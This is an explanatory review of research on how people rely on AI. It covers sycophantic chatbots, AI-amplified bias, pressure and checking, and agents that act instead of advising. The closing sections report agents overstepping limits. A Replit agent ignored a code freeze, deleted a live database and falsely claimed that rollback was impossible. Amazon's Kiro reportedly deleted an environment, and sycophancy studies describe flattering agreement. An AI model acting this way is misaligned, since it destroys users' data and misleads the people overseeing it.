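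The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. No one seems to have repeated the study yet with human participants and newer models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on messages written in a patient's style, but no real person had to decide what to mention or what to do with the answer. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), which bears more directly on missing information, 11 models, including GPT-5.5, often failed to ask for details they needed and recommended non-urgent care too early. Even if newer models know more medicine, they may still not make up for what the patient leaves out.

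### When the AI agrees too readily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how often GPT-5.4-mini goes along with its user. With no special instructions, the model sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of answers on three sets of two-choice questions, where a neutral model would do so about half the time. On a set of social situations and opinions, it accepted the user's assumptions without question in 50% of replies. Instructing it to put accuracy first cut that to 20%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model's final accuracy was 82% with this instruction and 60% without it.

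Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how such agreement affects people's judgement. They adapted a classic puzzle in which players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but many players guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. The 557 participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the chatbot then showed them another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

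| Chatbot's sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. It raised confidence only slightly, but nearly everyone in that group was wrong, and people who saw random sequences became much less confident.

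A perfectly logical player could make the same mistake. Suppose a player thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely rules, and that all numbers are from 1 to 20. The narrow rule allows eight sequences and the broad one allows 1,000, counting repeats and different orders. The chatbot shows 8, 10, 12, and the player assumes it drew this at random from the sequences the true rule allows. The player would then conclude that the narrow rule is 99% likely, because the chance of drawing 8, 10, 12 is 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. But if the chatbot picked 8, 10, 12 because it fits the player's guess, the example is not evidence for either rule.

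Batista and Griffiths prove this more generally. Let P(*h*) be the player's belief in a rule *h*, and suppose players state each rule as often as they believe it. The chatbot then shows an example *d* that fits the stated rule. Across players, the chance of seeing *d* is P(*d*), which is exactly the chance they would expect if the examples were honest evidence. The average belief in *h* afterwards is

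Σ<sub>*d*</sub> P(*d*) × [P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*)] = P(*h*)

P(*d*) cancels, and the probabilities P(*d* | *h*) add up to 1 over all examples. Players as a group get no closer to the truth, but each player who keeps seeing examples fitted to one guess grows more certain of that guess.

A chatbot may illustrate the player's guess to be helpful rather than to flatter, but the harm is the same. But the game lasted about five minutes and had low stakes, so it can't show how large the effect is when people discuss their health or their work.

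### Does agreement make people's decisions worse?

Other experiments have had mixed results. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of their chatbot, ranging from accuracy-first to strongly sycophantic. Average confidence rose by 0.38 on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the default one, but this difference was less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether anyone's judgement became less accurate.

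In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatting with an AI reduced people's errors on tasks with a right answer by about 0.12 standard deviations with the default version and 0.10 with a more sycophantic one, a difference that could be due to chance. On tasks without a right answer, both versions made people more certain, but the sycophantic one did so more (0.20 against 0.13). In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people took part in disputes, some invented and some from their own lives, in which outsiders would side against them. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right than those who got critical replies.

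Sycophancy was more harmful in a small study of novices. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one built to go along with their misconceptions and one built to correct them. With the agreeable chatbot, students kept more of their misconceptions, spent longer following unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the two chatbots. Most commercial chatbots probably fall between these extremes.

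The evidence that a chatbot's agreement makes people too certain is therefore stronger than the evidence that it generally makes them less accurate. A chatbot can supply enough useful information to outweigh the effect of its agreeableness, especially when the person's starting belief is roughly right. Users may also resist a less agreeable chatbot. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default for respect, satisfaction and trust (for trust, 3.7 against 4.3 out of 5). The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

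Dohnány and colleagues argue that in longer conversations, a chatbot's agreeableness and a vulnerable user's own biases can reinforce each other until a harmful belief takes hold. They call this "bidirectional belief amplification". Their framework is theoretical, and they don't measure how often this happens.

### How an AI learns a bias and passes it on

A mistake can also pass from one group of people to another through an AI's training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias through this process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

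Researchers first showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. The program labeled 65% of new arrays "more sad". The same program had almost no bias when trained on the correct answers.

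The program amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy as well as biased. Suppose 53 of 100 answers are "sad" and nothing in the arrays predicts which ones. A program that always answers "sad" will match 53 of them, while one that answers "sad" half the time at random will match about 50, so training favours the first. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial data. When they trained the program on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it called every array sad. When they instead used correct answers and changed just enough of them to make 53% "sad", the program's bias stayed at 3 points.

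Next, a new group of 50 people judged 300 arrays. They answered each one, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. They had shown no overall bias in earlier rounds without the program, but over these rounds they increasingly chose "more sad" as their first answer, before seeing the program's. The researchers repeated this with other people's answers in place of the program's, and with each source falsely labelled as the other. The table shows the results for all four groups.

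| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 51% | 61% | 33% |
| AI | person | 51% | 55% | 17% |
| people | AI | 49% | 55% | 32% |
| people | person | 51% on average | no detectable rise | 11% |

People drifted furthest when they saw the program's more biased answers and knew from the label that they came from an AI. The label had a larger effect than the answers themselves on whether people changed an answer after a disagreement.

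Glickman and Sharot followed the bias from people to a program and then to different people. They didn't retrain the program on the last group's answers, so their description of small errors snowballing into larger ones goes beyond what they tested. They also don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving right, each time before seeing an algorithm's estimate. After practice with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by only 2 points, but by 5 points in a longer follow-up. Relative to where people started, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

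Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants who briefly viewed these pictures then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

### When several AIs agree

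*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether consulting more than one AI helps people catch mistakes. It gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person predicted 50 outcomes of one kind: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an initial answer, read each AI's prediction and a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, while people on their own were right in about 64%.

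Three AIs helped a little more than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy was 74% with three AIs and 71% with one on the income task, and 68% with three and 64% with one on the dating task. Five AIs brought no further gain.

Whether the AIs agreed with each other had a larger effect. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority answer of three AIs.

| Task | Kept a right answer, AIs split 2–1 | Kept a right answer, AIs unanimous | Switched to the right answer, AIs split 2–1 | Switched to the right answer, AIs unanimous |
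|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% | 46% | 90% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% | 31% | 54% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% | 37% | 59% |

People followed the AIs more often when they were unanimous, whether the AIs were right or wrong. When a single AI dissented, people were much more likely to keep a right answer but less likely to correct a wrong one. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the rest in other ways.

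Agreement among several AIs is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. When a person who is right 64% of the time disagrees with one AI that is right 70% of the time, the AI is right in 57% of those disagreements, if their errors are independent. If three such AIs all disagree with the person and their errors are also independent of one another, they are right 88% of the time. If the three are copies of one another, the person still sees three advisers, but the figure stays at 57% because the second and third add no evidence.

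Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were simple decision rules that one method had produced from the same 500 past cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for all of them. The rules were not copies of each other, but they were not fully independent either, so their agreement carried some information, but less than three separate opinions would. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, although average ratings of pressure were low (1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6). Many people may instead have taken the repetition as evidence.

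AIs from different companies may have less in common than these did, but the user can make their answers less independent by asking them all the same flawed question. If the accounts employee asked three assistants why the company had ordered more packaging, and told none of them about the phone call, all three would start from the same mistake.

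## What do stress, deadlines and workload do to checking?

Short deadlines and competing tasks tend to make people check AI output less, although most of the effects are modest and some studies found the opposite. Acute stress and high stakes have no consistent effect. Skipping a check can also be the right decision for someone like the accounts employee, if the check would cost more than it saves or if they are so tired that they would add more errors than they caught.

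### Four kinds of pressure

On the last afternoon of the month, the employee is under several kinds of pressure at once. Studies often treat these pressures as one, though each could affect checking differently.

| Pressure | What it means | How it could reduce checking | How it could do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute stress | A short, intense reaction to a threat or demand | Attention narrows and memory suffers | The person becomes more alert |
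| Time pressure | Less time than the task needs | The person has no time to open the list | The person has no time to take in the AI's answer and keeps their own |
| Workload | Other tasks compete for attention | The person attends to the payroll instead | The person saves their attention for the riskiest payments |
| High stakes | More depends on the result | The person fears blame for overruling the AI | The person takes more care |

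In *From 911 to Hospital*, an interview study of 25 American ambulance clinicians, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) distinguish acute stress from the chronic stress that builds up over a career. An employee who has been overworked for months probably has both, but the experiments in this area test only short bursts of pressure.

Studies sometimes count task difficulty as workload, but it is a separate matter. In three online experiments reported in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice, relative to advice from other people, as the questions got harder. A deadline doesn't make the question itself harder. Reading a list of forty payments is easy with or without one, so results from difficult questions may not apply to it.

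### Less time to look

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need a minimum share to work reliably. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

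The researchers scored reliance from 0 (the expert ignored the AI) to 1 (the expert adopted its figure). An expert who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. At those scores, an expert who started 20 percentage points from the AI's estimate would move 9.6 points towards it without the countdown and 10.8 with it.

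The countdown did not make experts abandon right answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Experts changed a right estimate to a wrong one, in line with wrong AI advice, in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. Their wrong estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (28 points on average, compared with 19 without it), but the difference could be chance because there were few cases and the estimates varied widely.

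Part of the rise in reliance may also come from inconsistency in the experts' own estimates. They made their two estimates a fortnight apart, and someone who guesses in ten seconds will give less consistent answers even without an AI. The scoring can count some of that drift as movement towards the AI.

Among software developers, a shorter deadline went with a larger change. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) hired 40 experienced freelancers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. They recorded each developer's screen and keystrokes, then used an AI model to list the steps taken and estimate how many the same work would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved. A job that took 120 steps with AI and would have taken 200 without it scores (200 − 120) / 200 = 0.4.

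Developers with one hour scored 0.451 on average, and those with four hours scored 0.308. The one-hour group used the AI's output almost unchanged in 25.6% of the interactions the researchers classified, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group. The one-hour group also rejected the output less often (15.6% against 22.8%).

This is weaker evidence about deadlines than it looks. Padmakumar's team assumed that time pressure raises reliance, and used that assumption to test whether their score worked. More familiar measures showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. The share of code from AI was 15% in the hurried group and 5% in the other. That difference may well be real and the sample of 40 people too small to confirm it. Self-reported mental effort was almost the same in both groups. People who used output unchanged may also still have read it.

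*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes how people checked AI-written code at hackathons, where teams build software against the clock. Some participants preferred to take the code in small pieces that they could review, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Checking competed for time with building, debugging and presenting, and appeared to be among the first tasks they cut. Participants also said they couldn't judge code in areas they didn't understand, which more time would not necessarily fix. These are self-reports, so they can't show how many errors got through.

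Other studies have found that time pressure makes people rely on automation less. Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision may explain some of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation after they had made a decision, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both experiments, hurried people stayed close to what came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own decision.

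If this holds generally, a deadline increases reliance when the AI answers first and reduces it when the person does. Rosbach's result fits, because the experts could see the AI's figure when they made their second estimate. The puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave fit less well, since a 30-second limit did not make people rely on the AI more. When people delegate a task, the AI always goes first. By the time the employee sees the assistant's message, the assistant has paid all forty invoices, and an employee in a hurry will probably let the payments stand.

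### More to do at once

The experiment closest to the employee's afternoon comes from *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025). Thirty participants were in charge of simulated drones and had several tasks to do at once, with AI support on one of them. Each participant worked under low, medium and high workload, and the AI-supported task was sometimes high priority and sometimes low.

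As workload rose, participants did worse on the AI-supported task and relied more on the AI, especially when that task had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, although many were false. Alami and colleagues regard some of this as appropriate offloading, since a busy person has to leave some work to the machine. Participants' use of the AI's explanations depended on the task's priority, but workload had no significant effect on it. The employee was in a similar position, with a payroll to close and invoices that seemed to need no attention.

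Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 34 people (electroencephalography, or EEG) as they identified objects in distorted pictures. Participants had six seconds to choose among four answers, then saw the AI's answer and chose again. The AI was correct on about 80% of the pictures. The researchers used each person's EEG to sort the pictures into those that caused that person low or high mental workload.

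People's odds of resisting a wrong AI answer were about a tenth as high on high-workload pictures as on low-workload ones. If they resisted 80% of wrong answers at low workload, for example, they would resist only about 29% at high workload. People with AI did better than either people or the AI alone at low workload, but worse than the AI alone at high workload. High workload did not make them more likely to accept the AI's right answers, so they had not simply decided to trust it.

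The workload here came from the picture, not from other tasks. Someone who can't tell whether a blur is a cat or a bottle has nothing to check the AI's answer against. The scoring also exaggerates the drop. When the person and the AI gave different wrong answers, Zhang's team counted a switch to the AI's answer as over-reliance but left out cases where the person kept their own. People are wrong more often on hard pictures, so these switches can lower the score even if people are no more likely to give up a right answer.

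### Acute stress

Stress may impair some parts of a check but not others. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment, which involved no AI, in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress they still carried out the checklist steps they had rehearsed, but they communicated less well, remembered less about the case and were rated lower overall. If the same holds in an office, a stressed employee who always opens the payment list might still open it, but might not remember a supplier's phone call from three weeks earlier.

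Hou and colleagues report that stress can sharpen attention in people who feel able to cope, but tends to impair memory and organisation in those who don't.

McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, tested acute stress and AI advice together. They induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure where people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. They also used money to motivate some participants. Everyone then learned a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other.

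Both stress and money affected how people relied on the reliable AI, and money had the stronger effect. Neither had much effect, if any, on reliance on the unreliable AI. People took longer to go against the reliable AI than to follow it, and decisions were slowest among people who were both stressed and motivated by money. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret the slowness as a sign of more deliberate thought. It could also be hesitation, but either way these people were not rushing to accept the AI's advice.

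Researchers disagree about how much acute stress changes decisions, even when no AI is involved. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* found no evidence that stress changed a set of standard economic choices.

### Higher stakes

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found some support for the idea that people check more carefully when more depends on the answer. In the study, 85 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. The AI was wrong about half the reviews. One group received a fixed payment. The other was told they would lose 80 cents of a possible $2 bonus for each mistake on a high-stakes review, and 10 cents of a possible $1 bonus for each mistake on a low-stakes one.

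On high-stakes reviews, workers on performance pay, who stood to lose money, switched to the AI's right answers more often than those on fixed pay, and resisted its wrong answers about equally often. On low-stakes reviews, they resisted wrong answers less often. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves people's use of AI advice. But the effects were tiny, at about 0.02 on a scale where 1 would be complete separation between the groups. Accuracy was 49% with performance pay and 48% without it, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

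Johnson (2026), in a study also called *Raising the Stakes*, got the opposite result. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and that their £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other read that it was life-threatening and that their £4.50 bonus would shrink below 90%. The high-stakes group took longer over each case with AI, but was no more accurate and over-relied on the AI more. Johnson had expected this group to be more accurate and to over-rely less.

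Johnson's estimates also suggest that, with raised stakes, deliberating longer stopped helping people resist wrong advice but did no clear harm. Johnson reports a stronger result, that people who deliberated longer were more likely to give in. With low stakes, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that a person kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Raised stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, which roughly cancelled it (3.09 × 0.32 is about 1). The difference in stakes may not have felt large to participants, since both groups gave similarly high ratings of how important the diagnoses were.

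Money had a clearer benefit in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI was nearly always wrong. When people gained or lost 10 cents per answer, they asked for AI advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. In two of the three experiments that used money, the incentive raised accuracy only among people who had AI. They could improve just by ignoring the AI and using their own memory. Johnson's participants had no such easy alternative, because the cases were hard to judge and the AI was right more often than not. Extra effort may help mainly when people have a better source than the AI.

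### How far these results reach

The experiments suggest that people tend to check AI output less carefully when they have less time or more to do. Each experiment measured something different, so together they don't give a figure for how much less. They also don't show that people under pressure accept AI output without question. Even with a ten-second limit, the experts in Rosbach's study gave slightly more weight to their own estimates than to the AI's.

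Most of these studies had fewer than 60 participants, so chance could explain some of the differences in either direction. The AI systems were also wrong far more often than a company would tolerate in its payments software, as in the earlier experiments on over-reliance. A deadline could therefore have a larger or smaller effect at work than in these studies.

When people check less, they may have lost concentration, or they may have sensibly decided that the check isn't worth the time. We can't tell which without knowing what the check is worth.

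### What a check is worth, and to whom

A check is worth making when it saves more, on average, than it costs. Suppose that 2% of the company's payment batches contain a serious mistake, that reading the list catches 80% of these, and that each missed mistake costs the company 20,000. (These figures are invented.) A check then saves 0.02 × 0.80 × 20,000 = 320 on average. If reading the list takes time worth 10, the company gains 310 per check on average.

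Suppose the employee would bear 2% of any loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus. The check then saves them 0.02 × 320 = 6.4 on average but takes time and effort worth 10. It looks like a waste to the employee, even though the company's average saving of 320 is 32 times the value of that time and effort.

A deadline makes the mismatch worse, because the employee now has to take time from the payroll and the tax return to do the check. In the table, the cost of the check on a deadline day is 60. In the last row, the employee is also tired and catches only 40% of mistakes.

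| Situation | Check saves the company | Check saves the employee | Cost of the check | Share of the loss at which the check would pay for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 320 | 6.4 | 10 | 3.1% |
| Deadline | 320 | 6.4 | 60 | 18.8% |
| Deadline, tired employee | 160 | 3.2 | 60 | 37.5% |

In every row, checking is still worthwhile for the company but not for the employee. On an ordinary day it is almost worthwhile for the employee, and a little conscientiousness would be enough to make them check. At the deadline, they would have to bear more than nine times their current share of the loss before checking became worthwhile for them.

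The mismatch may be wider still, because a late tax return is noticed at once and attributed to the employee, while a double payment may go unnoticed for weeks and may look like the assistant's fault. The employee therefore has a stronger reason than the company to put the deadline ahead of the check.

A quicker check may not solve this. Suppose the employee only scans the supplier names for repeats, which costs 6 on deadline day and catches a quarter of the mistakes. On average, that saves the company 100 but the employee only 2, which is less than the check costs.

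Sometimes skipping the check is better for the company too. If reading the list would make the payroll miss the bank's cut-off, and missing the cut-off would cost the company 500, the check would cost more than the 320 it saves.

### When a tired person should leave the AI's work alone

Tired people can introduce errors when they check, but the calculation so far has assumed that checks only remove them. People under pressure may do better to rely on the AI.

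In three experiments, people under time pressure did better with AI than without it. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 medical providers to decide quickly whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers were right more often with an AI's summary and recommendation than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. Every case had a time limit, so the study can't show whether AI would have helped as much without one.

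In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) compared short and long deadlines. They asked 393 people to act as a city councillor and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the whole task, some for only the first or last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for making valid arguments, referring to the documents and judging how trustworthy they were, and lost points for errors such as invented facts.

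With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the start averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, however, people who began on their own tended to write better essays. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. The chatbot drew only on the seven documents, and the researchers found no misquotations when they tested it. The experiment therefore shows what a reliable assistant can do for someone in a hurry, but provides little evidence about whether people would catch an unreliable one's mistakes.

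In Rosbach's study, experts working against a countdown were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points without AI and 12.2 with it. With AI, they were slightly more accurate than experts who had neither AI nor a countdown, who were off by 13.6 points.

In all three experiments, people still made the final decision or wrote the essay themselves. Whether a tired person should hand over a task without checking the result depends on how often the person and the assistant each make mistakes. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of invoices wrong. Paying by hand, the employee gets 0.5% wrong when rested and 3% when exhausted. When checking the assistant's payments, the rested employee catches 80% of the errors but wrongly changes 0.2% of the correct ones, such as by cancelling a payment that was due. The exhausted employee catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct payments. The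 table shows how many of the forty payments would be wrong on average.

| Arrangement | Rested employee | Exhausted employee |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pays by hand | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Assistant pays, nobody checks | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Assistant pays, employee checks | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The rested employee should delegate and check the result, but the exhausted employee should delegate and leave it alone, because their corrections would add more errors than they removed. With these figures, a check by the exhausted employee helps only if it introduces errors into fewer than about one in 250 correct payments. Reading the list without changing it adds no errors, so a tired person who sees something odd could leave a note and look again in the morning, if the payment can wait or the bank can reverse it.

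The table assumes that the assistant has the same error rate whoever gives the instructions. But an exhausted employee may also write a vaguer request or forget to record a cancellation. If that raised the assistant's error rate from 1% to 3%, unchecked delegation would produce as many wrong payments as an exhausted employee paying by hand.

Even an exhausted employee who remembered the phone call could leave thirty-eight invoices to the assistant and look only at the two from the packaging supplier.

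## What changes when the AI acts instead of advising?

When an AI carries out a delegated task, no person has to act on its output first, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it. The agent also needs permission to change things, works faster than a person can follow, and decides many details the person never specified. As a result, a person can approve a task and get an outcome they would have refused.

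### The step that disappears

If the assistant had only advised, the accounts employee would have entered the forty payments by hand and come across the packaging supplier's name. That dull work would have served as a check, though nobody designed it as one, and the check is lost when the work is delegated to an AI.

People who carry out an AI's advice themselves can still miss an error in it. Amazon describes an incident on its shopping site in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread so far.

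Removing human review doesn't always make results worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, accepting every AI output without review would have led to nine fewer errors than the person and the AI made together. But an AI's record as an adviser is a poor guide to how it will perform as an agent, because an agent can make mistakes that an adviser can't, such as deleting a file.

Many companies already let AI act instead of only advising. Cyprus Mail's *Businesses urged to rethink human oversight as AI takes on finance tasks* (2026) reports a survey by the market research firm IDC in which 24% of organisations had AI agents in live use for finance tasks.

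### Permissions, speed and small choices

People often give an agent wider permissions than they realise. In September 2026, Muse, Meta's personal agent, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Robb had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that it would make the permission prompt clearer.

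Accounts departments traditionally divide permissions among several people. One employee adds suppliers to the system, another approves invoices and a third releases the money, so an error or fraud has to get past all of them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can undo this arrangement by giving one agent access to email, purchasing, the accounting system and payments.

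An AI agent's speed makes it harder for a person to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* takes its headline from a developer's complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Reading that many file names at one per second would take a person more than 13 hours.

Slower agents can also do a lot before anyone notices. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* recounts two cases at unnamed companies, described by Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so has a commercial interest in such stories. At a large American retailer, an employee's faulty instructions led an AI to email over 18,000 customers about nonexistent refunds and cancellations in less than six hours. An employee writing those emails by hand would probably have heard the first complaints after a few dozen. At an electronics company, a mistaken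 prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

Instructions can also leave choices open. For example, "Pay all open supplier invoices" doesn't specify what to do about two invoices from one supplier, a changed account number or a low bank balance. A colleague would decide from what they know about the company, or would ask, but an agent may decide without showing that the instruction didn't cover the case.

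Suppose a task involves 50 such choices, and each has a 99% chance of being acceptable to the employee. If the choices are independent, the chance that the employee would accept all 50 is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. With 200 choices, it is about 13%. Most unwanted choices will be harmless, such as an odd file name, but the employee can't tell beforehand which ones will matter.

### Task, operation and outcome

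Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the problem as a gap between three levels. The person authorises a task in ordinary language, but permissions and prompts apply to operations, such as running a command or editing a record. The harm appears in the outcome, which may depend on dozens of operations. Huang notes that an approval record might show 47 approvals without showing what the approved operations lead to.

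An invented variation on the month-end payments shows how this can happen. The employee again tells the assistant to pay all open supplier invoices.

1. The bank rejects one payment because the supplier's account no longer exists.
2. The assistant searches the company's email and finds a message, apparently from the supplier, with a new account number.
3. It updates the supplier's details in the ledger.
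4. The main bank account is short of money, so the assistant transfers some from the account that holds the tax payment.
5. It compares the new payment with the ledger, finds that they match, and sends the money.

The message came from a fraudster, and the company has lost part of its tax money. Bookkeepers look up bank details, correct old records and move money between accounts all the time, so the employee might well have agreed to each step on its own. But the employee would not have agreed to send the tax money to an account number from an unverified email. The comparison in the last step gave no protection, because the assistant checked the payment against a number it had entered itself.

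Huang suggests a strict test, drawn from a Google DeepMind framework, under which an instruction defines a task only if someone can formally specify the expected outcome. Otherwise, it gives the agent freedom to decide what to do. Huang accepts that most use of agents would fail this test. Most instructions between colleagues would fail it too, but colleagues manage because they share a rough idea of what nobody would want and can ask when unsure.

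Huang applies the three levels to the Replit, AWS and email incidents described below. The incidents fit only partly because, although nobody had approved the outcomes, in each case the agent reportedly made at least one deletion that the person would probably have refused if asked about it alone. They are therefore better evidence of missing limits on single operations than of harmless steps adding up to harm.

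### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. By the ninth day he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change. The agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's count. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

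Lemkin's team had assumed that the version of the app they were working on had its own database, but Replit used a single database for both that version and the live app. The team had also relied on the freeze, which was only an instruction in the chat that Replit had no way to enforce. Separate databases would have protected the live records whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

The agent then nearly made the loss permanent by telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin believed this at first, although Replit's documentation described the rollback function, as The Stack pointed out. He later recovered the data himself. Patrick Purvis, a Replit spokesperson, explains in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had hallucinated, or made up, its answer.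 SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin's trust in the claim was a second error, one of ordinary over-reliance on advice, in the middle of a delegated task. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he knew by then.

News reports emphasized the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". An agent produces such explanations the same way it produces any other text, so they are poor evidence of what went wrong.

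Replit did not dispute the agent's role. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating live databases from those used for development. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin afterwards advised being completely sure which data an agent can access.

### The AWS outage

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. GeekWire reports both accounts. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

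Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error", not AI. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a person typing commands. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon also says the permissions were broader than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

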